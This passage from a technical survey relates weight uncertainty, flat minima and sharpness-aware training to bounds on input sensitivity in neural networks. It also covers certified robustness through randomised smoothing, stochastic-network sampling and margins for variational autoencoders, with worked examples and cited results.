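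Suppose $\|w\|=1$ and the score is 1 above the threshold at which the label changes. Gaussian noise with $s=0.1$ per pixel has a typical length of 2.8, but the resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Noise must therefore shift the score by ten standard deviations to flip the label, which happens with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. An adversary can flip the label with a perturbation of length 1, little more than a third of the typical length of the noise.

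The results of Carannante and colleagues show a similar gap. Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 has a typical length of 12.5 over 784 pixels, and their ordinary network still classified 70 percent of the digits correctly. An attack at level 0.2 reduced accuracy to 14 percent, although its length was at most 5.6 if the level is the step per pixel, as is usual for this attack. Petersen and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness can require different training. When they left out the covariances, small training noise protected networks against random noise, but only rather large training noise protected them against the attack.

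Measuring the spread of the output gives more information than counting errors. In the linear model, a standard deviation of 0.1 under noise with $s=0.1$ implies $\|w\|=1$, from which one can calculate that an adversary needs a perturbation of length 1. In a nonlinear network, this calculation holds only where the function is close to linear. For example, a network might output 0.9 until the perturbation reaches 1 along one particular direction, then drop to 0.1. Noise with $s=0.1$ almost never reaches 1 along that direction, so the output shows no errors and practically no spread, but an adversary who knows the direction still needs only a perturbation of length 1.

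## Bounding input sensitivity through uncertainty over the weights

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so any change to the input has the same effect as some change to that matrix. A posterior over the weights describes how the prediction varies when the weights change. Given the size of the first-layer weights and the width of the posterior, the variance of the prediction under that posterior can therefore bound the input gradient, and so how much a very small adversarial perturbation can change the prediction.

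### Turning an input change into a weight change

Let $W$ be the first-layer weight matrix and $\delta$ a perturbation of a nonzero input $x$. Take

$$D=\frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Since $x^\top x=\|x\|^2$, multiplying $D$ by $x$ gives $W\delta$, and so

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+D)x.$$

The original network at $x+\delta$ has exactly the same output as the network with first-layer weights $W+D$ at $x$, because the later layers receive the same input in both cases. This holds for perturbations of any size and for any later layers.

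Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this choice of $D$ because it is the smallest matrix that works. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\|D\|_F=\frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|x\|}\le\frac{\|W\|_2\,\|\delta\|}{\|x\|},$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. If $\|W\|_2=2$ and $\|x\|=10$, a perturbation of length 1 corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.2.

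The same structure relates the two gradients. Write $a=Wx$ for the first layer's result and $r=\partial f/\partial a$ for the output's sensitivity to it. By the chain rule, $\nabla_Wf=rx^\top$ and $\nabla_xf=W^\top r$. The first has norm $\|r\|\|x\|$ and the second has norm at most $\|W\|_2\|r\|$, so eliminating $\|r\|$ gives Ma and Ying's bound:

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_Wf\|_F.$$

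### From weight variance to the input gradient

Ma and Ying study a single set of weights. Combining their inequality with a mean-field posterior takes one more step, which is an elementary derivation and not a theorem from their paper. Suppose $q$ gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Near the posterior mean $\mu$, the output is approximately $f(x,\mu)+\nabla_wf\cdot(w-\mu)$. The variance of this linear approximation is

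$$v=\sigma^2\|\nabla_wf\|^2\ge\sigma^2\|\nabla_Wf\|_F^2,$$

because the first-layer weights $W$ are some of the weights in $w$. Substituting into the gradient bound gives

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W\|_2\sqrt v}{\sigma\|x\|},$$

with $W$ and both gradients evaluated at the posterior mean.

For $\|W\|_2=2$, $\sqrt v=0.1$, $\sigma=0.05$ and $\|x\|=10$, the bound is $0.2/0.5=0.4$. To first order, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.04. If an adversary can change every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.01, the perturbation can have length 0.28, which raises the limit on the output change to 0.112.

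The denominator $\sigma\|x\|$ is the standard deviation that the uncertain weights cause in each entry of $a$. Dividing $\sqrt v$ by it gives a limit on how strongly the later layers respond to $a$, while $\|W\|_2$ limits how strongly $a$ responds to the input. If the weights have different standard deviations, the smallest standard deviation of any entry of $a$ therefore replaces $\sigma\|x\|$. The bound becomes tighter if $v$ includes only the variance from the first-layer weights.

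### Where the variance bound breaks down

The bound requires the linearised variance, but most practitioners estimate variance by sampling. The two can differ greatly, as they do for a single steep unit, $f=1/(1+e^{-100\,w\cdot x})$, with the same $\sigma$ and $\|x\|$ as before and a posterior mean of length 2 that is orthogonal to $x$. Its input gradient at the posterior mean has length 50. The linearised standard deviation is 12.5, which is too large for a probability but gives the correct bound of 50. The sampled standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so using it would give a false bound of at most 2. The posterior predictive mean has a slope of only about 1.6 because it averages the step over many draws. A bound at the posterior mean therefore applies to a different predictor from the one that averages samples.

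The bound is also local, since it limits the gradient only at $x$. Ma and Ying extend their result to a neighbourhood by assuming that the weight gradient at $x$ stays below $C(\|\nabla_wf\|+1)$ for all weights within a distance $R$ of the trained ones. Because a change in the input is equivalent to a change in the weights, the input gradient then stays below $C\|W\|_2(\|\nabla_wf\|+1)/\|x\|$ for all perturbations up to length $R\|x\|/\|W\|_2$. In the numerical example $\|\nabla_wf\|=\sqrt v/\sigma=2$, so with $C=1$ the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and holds for perturbations up to length $5R$. This would be a certificate if one could prove the values of $C$ and $R$ for a given network, but that is about as hard as bounding the input gradient directly.

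For a linear model $f=w\cdot x$, the variance contributes nothing to the bound. Here $v=\sigma^2\|x\|^2$, and the bound reduces to $\|\nabla_xf\|\le\|W\|_2$, which is true by definition. This agrees with the earlier linear example, where the slope could grow tenfold without changing any variance.

A small variance can also come from a narrow posterior. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the linearised standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the bound remains 0.4. A fixed threshold on $v$ therefore cannot indicate robustness across networks. Within one network with a common $\sigma$, the ratio $\sqrt v/\|x\|$ still ranks inputs by their bounds.

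Finally, posterior samples rarely move the weights far enough in the direction that corresponds to an adversary's perturbation. Suppose the first layer has 100 units and 784 inputs. A posterior sample moves its 78,400 weights by a total distance of about $0.05\times280=14$, seventy times the 0.2 that corresponds to a perturbation of length 1. But the movement along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a shift of 0.2 along the adversary's direction is four standard deviations and happens in about one sample in 30,000. If the output is flat up to that point and then drops, a few hundred samples will almost certainly agree with each other and miss the drop.

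### How variational training penalises sharp minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss rises slowly when the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Let $L$ be the average training loss and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The variational objective contains the expected loss under $q$, and a second-order expansion gives

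$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)]\approx L(\mu)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so between two minima with equal loss this term favours the flatter one.

For squared loss, and a network that fits its training data exactly, Ma and Ying show that this trace is the average squared weight gradient:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_wf(x_i)\|^2.$$

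The average linearised variance at the training inputs is therefore $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. With $\sigma$ fixed, flatness and low epistemic variance on the training set are the same property.

Training usually adjusts $\sigma$ as well, which makes the bound harder to use. The KL term favors wide distributions, and with a weak prior the best standard deviation for a weight is $1/\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the total loss in that weight. Suppose the output has slope $s$ in some weight at each of 100 training inputs, with unit noise in the labels. Then $h=100s^2$ and the fitted standard deviation is $1/(10s)$. The weight contributes a variance of 0.01 at those inputs whatever the value of $s$, because a steeper function gets a narrower posterior and the two effects cancel in $v$. The slope can still be recovered from $\sqrt v/\sigma$, so anyone who uses the bound has to report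 $\sigma$ alongside the variance.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a way to train for flat minima without a posterior. It replaces the loss at $w$ with the largest loss within a distance $\rho$ of $w$. At a minimum, this adds about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature, whereas the variational objective adds $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures. The two methods can therefore rank minima differently. For example, the variational term is smaller at a minimum with curvatures 10 and 0 than at one with curvatures 6 and 6, but the SAM term is larger.

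Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, found an exact relationship between the methods. They treat the expected negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's mean and second moment, and replace it by the tightest convex function that lies below it. With $\sigma$ fixed, the relaxed problem is to minimise

$$\sup_e\Big[L(m+e)-\frac{\|e\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]$$

plus a penalty on the size of $m$. A soft penalty on the weight change $e$ takes the place of SAM's hard limit. They prove that for every $\rho$ there is a $\sigma$, with a matching penalty on $m$, for which the two problems have the same minimisers, provided that SAM's worst weight change uses the whole radius. SAM therefore finds the mean of a Gaussian posterior under a relaxed objective, but it does not optimise the variational objective itself, and its $\sigma$ is an input rather than an estimate. Möllenhoff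 and Khan also derive a version that learns a separate variance for each weight.

The maximum has an advantage over the expectation for robustness because it includes the rare direction $D$. If an example's loss stays low for every weight change of length $\rho$, it also stays low for every input perturbation up to length $\rho\|x\|/\|W\|_2$. With $\rho=0.05$ and the earlier norms, this radius is 0.25. The radius is not a certificate, however, because SAM controls the average loss over the training set and estimates the maximum with a single gradient step. An average loss of 0.001 over 60,000 examples allows a loss of 60 on one of them.

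### What theorems about flat minima establish

The gradient bound and the formula for $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ together give Ma and Ying's result for flat minima:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

This is a valid bound on the average squared gradient at the training inputs. In experiments with small images, weight gradients and input gradients also rose and fell together across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes.

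The factor in front can distort the comparison, because multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the second by ten makes $\|W\|_2$ ten times as large without changing the function. Ma and Ying argue that gradient training keeps the layers balanced, and in a network trained on images of clothing they saw the norm grow only from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, still found that the factor varies enough to obscure the relationship with flatness. They replaced the minimum over inputs with a more stable average and derived a version that uses the weights of all layers. They also warn against measuring flatness with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because large weights can make its curvature very small without improving the network.

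Ma and Ying also use the fact that stochastic gradient descent stays at the minimum to bound how far the output can move near a training point. The constant in the simplest version of the bound includes $\sqrt{4np/\eta}$ for $n$ training examples, $p$ weights and learning rate $\eta$. With 60,000 examples, a million weights and $\eta=0.1$, this is about 1.5 million, so the simplest version is too loose to be useful for a network of ordinary size. Versions that assume higher moments are also stable have smaller constants.

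Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, examined the old hypothesis that flat minima make networks robust. They calculated relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, for the last layer of a classifier. They concluded that flatness implies local but not global robustness, and observed that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

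A bound on relative flatness makes this observation less surprising. For last-layer weights $V$, features $h$ and class probabilities $p$, relative flatness is at most $\|V\|_F^2\|h\|^2(1-\|p\|^2)$. With two classes, the last factor is 0.5 when both are equally likely but only 0.002 when one has probability 0.999. Low curvature at an input can therefore result from high confidence alone, even if the prediction is wrong.

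*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that even the local guarantee needs a correction, because the certificate of Walter and colleagues omits a first-order term. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but they need not be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input of a label-1 example to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the certificate's bound of 0.000011.

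Opazo's repaired bound keeps the gradient. If the features change by $d$, the loss rises by at most

$$\|d\|\,\|\nabla_h\ell\|+\frac{K^2}{8}\|d\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the example and $K$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. In the counterexample this exceeds the true increase by less than 0.1 percent. The certified radius for a loss increase of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.03 to 0.0004. In five networks trained on CIFAR-10, feature perturbations of up to 0.3 percent in the gradient direction always raised the loss by more than the curvature term alone. The repaired bound held every time, though for perturbations of 1 percent it was typically 38 times too large. It limits changes in the features, so a guarantee for the input also requires a Lipschitz constant for all the layers before them.

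Ma and Ying avoid this error because they assume squared loss and an exact fit, which make the loss gradient zero at every training example. With cross-entropy, no finite weights make it zero, so a proof for ordinary classifiers has to keep the gradient term.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) uses the derivatives of the whole network to relate input perturbations to weight changes. For a single output and a single data point, its theorem matches an input perturbation of length $\gamma$ with a weight change of length at most $\gamma\|\nabla_xf\|/\|\nabla_wf\|$. This holds only to first order. For $f=wx^2$ at $w=x=1$, increasing $x$ by 1 raises the output from 1 to 4. Matching that output takes a weight change of 3, but the theorem allows only 2. The limit on the weight change also depends on the input gradient, so it cannot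 be used to bound that gradient when it is unknown.

Their second theorem concerns data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the inputs. If the copies cover a small ball around every input, the sharpest zero-loss solution on the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one on the original data. The theorem compares only these two extremes and allows them to be equally sharp, so it does not guarantee that augmentation makes a particular trained network flatter.

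*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to vary with adversarial robustness, and instead measures flatness of the loss on attacked inputs. This is compatible with Ma and Ying's correlation because theirs concerns gradients at the training points rather than the effect of an attack of fixed size.

### Sensitivity to an injected training point

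Epistemic variance has an exact link to another kind of robustness. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, study estimates of the form

$$v=\nabla_wf^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla_wf,$$

where $\Sigma$ is usually an approximate covariance of the weights. The linearised variance in the gradient bound is the case $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$. Another choice is $\Sigma=H^{-1}/n$, the covariance of a Gaussian approximation to the posterior around a minimum.

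With that choice, $v$ measures how far an adversary can move the prediction by adding a training point. Suppose the adversary adds the very input $x$ of interest, with a label that differs from the current prediction by $c$, and gives its squared error a small weight $\lambda$ relative to an ordinary example. The extra term pulls the weights with a force of $\lambda c\nabla_wf/n$. The curvature $H$ resists, so the weights move by $H^{-1}\lambda c\nabla_wf/n$. Multiplying by $\nabla_wf$ again gives the change in the prediction:

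$$f_{\text{new}}(x)-f(x)\approx\lambda c\,v.$$

Schmitt and colleagues prove this with an error of order $\lambda^2/n^2$. They assume bounded second derivatives, an invertible Hessian and training that has reached a local minimum. They do not assume a Gaussian posterior, so $v$ keeps this meaning even where its interpretation as a posterior variance is doubtful.

An attack at test time changes $x$ but not the weights, so its effect depends on the input gradient instead. In the earlier linear example, where $v=0.01$, one extra label that is off by 1 moves the prediction by 1/101 whether the slope is 2 or 20. The same input perturbation, however, moves the prediction ten times as far when the slope is 20 as when it is 2.

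One can still put this variance into the gradient bound. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$, and for $\Sigma=H^{-1}/n$ it equals $1/(n\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The result is

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\sqrt{n\,\lambda_{\max}\,v}.$$

With 50,000 training examples, $\lambda_{\max}=10$, $v=0.01$ and the earlier norms, the bound is about 14. For the posterior with $\sigma=0.05$ and the same $v$, it is 0.4. A single sharp direction is enough to make the bound this loose, because the posterior is very narrow in that direction, so even a steep dependence on the weights along it adds little to the variance.

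## Obtaining guarantees from noise inside the network

Variational networks already have noise in their weights or latent code, and this noise can mask an input perturbation from later layers. If the noise makes the internal activations at $x$ and $x+\delta$ hard to tell apart, the label probabilities at the two inputs must be similar, however steep the later layers are. This gives stability guarantees for perturbations of a definite size, not just very small ones.

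### Why later layers cannot separate overlapping distributions

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at some layer, and suppose the network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each activation. The later layers then receive a draw from a Gaussian centred at $\phi(x)$, or at $\phi(x+\delta)$ when the input is perturbed by $\delta$. Where the two Gaussians overlap, the same draw could have come from either input, and the later layers process it the same way in both cases.

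The Rényi divergence measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are from coinciding. For an order $\alpha>1$ it is

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as $\alpha$ grows. For Gaussians with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variance $s^2$ in every coordinate, the expectation is $\exp\big(\alpha(\alpha-1)\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2/(2s^2)\big)$, and so

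$$D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The argument also depends on the data processing inequality, under which applying the same function to draws from both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The network's output is computed from the noisy activations, so it cannot contain more information than they do about which input was used.

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) combines these facts for noise at any layer. If $\Delta$ is the furthest that an allowed perturbation can move $\phi$, the output distributions at $x$ and $x+\delta$ have a Rényi divergence of at most $\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. For noise at the input, $\Delta$ is the attack radius $\varepsilon$. For noise at a deeper layer, bounding $\Delta$ requires a Lipschitz constant for the layers before it.

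The theorem also covers other noise from the exponential family, whose densities have the form $\exp(\langle\theta,t(z)\rangle-u(\theta)+k(z))$. The bound is then the largest change that a shift of size $\Delta$ can cause in $\langle\theta,t(z)\rangle+k(z)$. For Laplace noise with scale $b$, the log density is $-|z|/b$ plus a constant, so the bound is $\Delta/b$, with $\Delta$ measured in the L1 norm. Gaussian noise requires a separate formula because the change a shift causes in $z^2$ grows without limit away from the centre.

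For $s=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.25$, the KL divergence is at most 0.125, and a conversion from Pinot and colleagues implies that no class probability can change by more than 0.248. The exact limit for two Gaussians is $2\Phi(\Delta/2s)-1\approx0.197$, so a class with probability above 0.70 keeps its majority.

The limit of 0.197 applies at every input, whatever the uncertainty there. Uncertainty matters only for the label, which is safe if its probability starts far enough above one half. To see how far, suppose there are two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The nearest distribution in which the first class has lost its majority is the even split, at a Rényi divergence of order 2 equal to $-\log(4p(1-p))$. With noise at the input, the perturbation creates a divergence of at most $\|\delta\|^2/s^2$. The label therefore cannot change while

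$$\|\delta\|<s\sqrt{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}.$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version for any number of classes and chooses the order $\alpha$ that gives the largest radius. For $s=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.45 with order 2 and 0.48 with the best order. The paper also uses Laplace noise of scale $b$ to certify an L1 radius, which for two classes is $-b\log(2(1-p))$.

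### Certifying a label from noisy votes

The Rényi radius is valid but smaller than it needs to be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common label.

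Suppose class A wins a share $p$ of the votes at $x$. The inputs that the classifier labels A could form a region of any shape. For a given perturbation, the worst shape is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, because no other region of the same probability loses as much when the noise shifts. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart. The boundary of such a half-space lies at a distance $s\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, so after the perturbation the share of A is at least

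$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{s}\right).$$

This exceeds one half, so A remains the answer, as long as $\|\delta\|<s\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If there are more than two classes and the runner-up has a share of $p_B$, the radius is $\tfrac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$.

The table gives two-class radii for $s=0.25$.

| Vote share of the winner | Entropy of the votes | Rényi radius, best order | Exact radius |
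|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 0.64 | 0.77 |

This qualifies as a stability claim because its premise concerns only the uncertainty at $x$. It also limits how much the vote share can change. For a perturbation of length 0.25, a share of 0.99 cannot fall below 0.91, whereas a share of 0.80 can fall to 0.44.

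The uncertainty here is disagreement among the labels the network assigns to noisy copies of an input. It differs from the classifier's confidence, because a network that gives class A a probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy labels them all A, so the vote entropy is zero. It also differs from variance over the weights, which are fixed in this method. For an input at distance $d$ from a linear classifier's boundary, the vote share is $\Phi(d/s)$ and the certified radius is exactly $d$. The vote share therefore reflects the distance to the boundary, which the posterior variance of the earlier linear model did not.

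Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about the classifier, which may even be random, so their guarantee covers a variational network that draws new weights for every noisy copy of the input. However, disagreement caused by the weights can make the certified radius needlessly small. If a fifth of the sampled networks predict B for every input, the share of predictions for A can never exceed 0.80, and the radius stays at 0.21 or less even if no perturbation changes any network's label.

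Nobody can compute the vote share of a deep network exactly, so a certificate uses a lower confidence limit calculated from a finite number of votes. If all 100 noisy copies receive the same label, the share is at least 0.955 with 99 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.42. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 0.83.

The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified about 49 percent of test images as correct within an L2 radius of 0.5, while the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. For a radius of 3, the certified share was 12 percent and the ordinary accuracy 44 percent. A perturbation of length 1 could move one pixel value across its full range, or change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. By comparison, noise with $s=0.25$ on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a typical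 length of 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5. The method thus uses tolerance of large random noise to guarantee protection against a small adversarial perturbation, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes the method as the state of the art for certifying images in the L2 norm.

### What carries over to random weights

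A variational network with random first-layer weights smooths its own activations. Suppose the entries of the first-layer matrix $W$ are independent Gaussians under $q$, with mean matrix $M$ and common standard deviation $\sigma$. Each entry of $Wx$ is a sum of independent Gaussians, so

$$Wx\sim N\big(Mx,\;\sigma^2\|x\|^2I\big).$$

If $x+\delta$ has the same length as $x$, the perturbation shifts the mean by $M\delta$ and leaves the covariance alone. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the rest of the network, with $\sigma\|x\|$ in place of $s$. The majority label among sampled networks survives while

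$$\|M\delta\|<\sigma\|x\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is its share of the votes. This is an elementary consequence of their theorem, not a result that they state. Since $\|M\delta\|\le\|M\|_2\|\delta\|$, it certifies the L2 radius $\sigma\|x\|\Phi^{-1}(p)/\|M\|_2$. With the earlier values $\sigma=0.05$, $\|x\|=10$ and $\|M\|_2=2$, the factor in front of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.25. The radii are therefore those in the last column of the table, including 0.58 for $p=0.99$.

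The share $p$ can also be an average probability. Cohen and colleagues cite a generalisation that replaces the votes with any function whose values lie between 0 and 1. For two classes, $p$ can then be the posterior predictive mean $\bar f(x)$ under $q$, and the relevant uncertainty is the total entropy. Low mutual information does not guarantee a positive radius, since the ambiguous photograph from earlier has zero mutual information and a radius of zero.

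Unlike the gradient bound from the weight variance, this certificate needs no linear approximation, and ordinary samples are enough to estimate $p$. It also gives a sensible certified radius of zero for the single steep unit where the earlier bound failed, because the sampled networks split evenly there.

The conditions are strict:

- The first-layer weights must be independent of each other and of all later weights under $q$. A mean-field posterior satisfies this, but an exact posterior generally does not.
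- The standard deviations must be equal. With unequal ones, the covariance of $Wx$ depends on the direction of $x$ as well as its length.
- The first layer must be fully connected. A convolution reuses the same weights at many positions, which correlates the noise.
- The attacker must choose $\delta$ before the weights are drawn. A system that stores ten sets of weights and reuses them is deterministic, and an attacker can target those ten networks directly.

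Unequal norms cause a subtler problem. If the perturbation changes $\|x\|$ from 10 to 10.5, the standard deviation of every activation grows by 5 percent. Later layers can detect this from the spread across units, more easily in wider layers. The change in variance alone adds about 0.25 to the KL divergence for 100 units, but about 25 for 10,000 units, enough to make the two inputs almost perfectly distinguishable. Rescaling every input to length 10 before the first layer removes the problem without enlarging the perturbation much. A perturbation of length 0.58 has a length of at most 0.60 after the rescaling.

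A narrow posterior gives a weak certificate. With $\sigma=0.005$ instead of 0.05, a vote share of 0.99 certifies a radius of only 0.058. Even with $\sigma=0.05$, certifying a radius of 1 requires a vote share $p>\Phi(4)$, which takes about 145,000 unanimous votes to establish at 99 percent confidence. This agrees with the earlier estimate that about one posterior sample in 30,000 reveals a drop at that distance. Other certificates enclose the weights in intervals.

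### How sampling changes measured robustness

A deployed stochastic network averages a finite number of draws, and an attacker usually computes the perturbation from other draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this mismatch. Let $m$ be the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival, and $g$ its input gradient, both averaged over the draws used for prediction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the attack and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If the scores are linear in the input and $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, the prediction survives against that rival exactly when

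$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\theta}>\|\delta\|.$$

With $m=\|g\|=0.4$, a perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 1. An attack at an angle of 60 degrees needs a length of 2, so it fails if its length is 1.5.

Drawing more samples for the attack makes its gradient less noisy, which typically reduces the angle $\theta$ and makes the attack stronger. Drawing more samples for the prediction also reduces $\theta$, but it shortens $g$ because random parts of the individual gradients cancel. The product $\|g\|\cos\theta$ is the slope along the attack direction, and its expected value does not depend on the number of prediction samples. Däubener and Fischer therefore predicted that only the attacker's sample size would matter much.

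They tested this with a single-step attack of L2 length 1.5 on photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST) and length 0.3 on CIFAR-10. In every network they examined, accuracy under attack fell as the attack used more draws, and they saw the same pattern with 100-step attacks. The next table fixes the attack at 100 draws and varies the number of draws used for prediction. The "infinite mixture" is a network with random weights that they trained by maximum likelihood instead of variational inference.

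| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 draw | Clean accuracy, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network, clothing | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture, clothing | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise of variance 0.1, clothing | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout at rate 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The infinite mixture gained about three points under attack from extra prediction draws, and the other networks changed by less than one.

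The two clothing networks with random weights have the same architecture, but the mixture's predictions varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.047 against 0.019, and the mixture was also more robust. This need not contradict the certificates, where agreement implies robustness, because a certificate compares inputs to one network at a fixed noise level, while Däubener and Fischer compare networks with different amounts of noise.

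Part of this protection also comes from the angle between the attack direction and the gradient of the sampled prediction. In a linear model where attack and prediction both use the exact posterior average, the angle is zero and this part of the protection disappears. It therefore comes from the sampling procedure, not from the posterior predictive mean.

The sufficient condition proved for nonlinear networks assumes a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. The networks were smoothed with input noise of variance 0.1 to enforce this limit. The share of images that met the condition still fell towards zero as the attack grew, so the proved condition guarantees little against attacks of realistic size. The linear condition predicted the measured accuracy well for small attacks.

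### Margins for variational autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, the noise is in the hidden code. The output is an image, which changes a little under almost any perturbation, so a guarantee has to allow for some change. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a model $r$-robust to a perturbation if the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the original output, which they take to be the reconstruction from the mean code $\mu(x)$.

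Their margin follows the same reasoning as randomised smoothing. The encoder produces a Gaussian code with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i(x)$, and to first order a perturbation shifts the mean by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\mu$. If $p$ is the probability that the unperturbed reconstruction stays within $r$, the worst possible decoder still satisfies the criterion for all perturbations shorter than

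$$\frac{\min_i\sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}.$$

With a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, $p=0.99$ and a Jacobian norm of 2, the margin is 0.12. A small Jacobian helps for the same reason that small mean weights $M$ help in the weight-noise certificate.

The margin depends on two approximations. The first is a first-order formula, which for a ReLU encoder is exact only until the perturbation crosses a kink. The second is that a perturbation leaves the encoder's standard deviations unchanged, which corresponds to the equal-norm condition for weights. Camuto and colleagues justify this assumption with attacks on three image data sets, where most of the damage came from changes in the encoder's mean. Fixing the standard deviations makes the assumption exact.

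Increasing the encoder noise $\sigma$ raises $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ if $p$ stays fixed, but more noise can also lower $p$. Suppose the code is one-dimensional and the decoder is linear, with a slope that lets the code move by 1 before the output leaves the allowed ball. Then $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls from 0.96 at $\sigma=0.25$ to 0.85 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.48 at $\sigma=1$. Suppose instead that the decoder fails only when the code lies between 0.10 and 0.25 above its original mean. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 then increases $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from 0.10 to 1.56. With a fixed decoder, extra noise therefore helps when the failures occupy regions that are narrow compared with the noise.

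Camuto and colleagues trained MNIST models with a constant between 0 and 1 added to the encoder's standard deviations. Larger constants gave larger estimated margins and better reconstructions under attack. Each decoder was trained at its own noise level and may have become smoother as a result, so the experiment does not separate the noise's direct effect from its effect on training.

They also studied the $\beta$-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the variational objective by $\beta$. For a fixed decoder, they show that the best code distribution is

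$$q(z\mid x)\propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ weakens the influence of the input on the code. With a standard normal prior, a linear decoder of slope 1 and an output variance of 1/99, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 increases the standard deviation of the code from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers the encoder's slope from 0.99 to 0.91. In the trained networks, the encoder variance also grew with $\beta$, the Jacobian shrank, and the estimated margins increased. If $\beta$ is too large, reconstructions become so poor that the model fails the criterion even without a perturbation.

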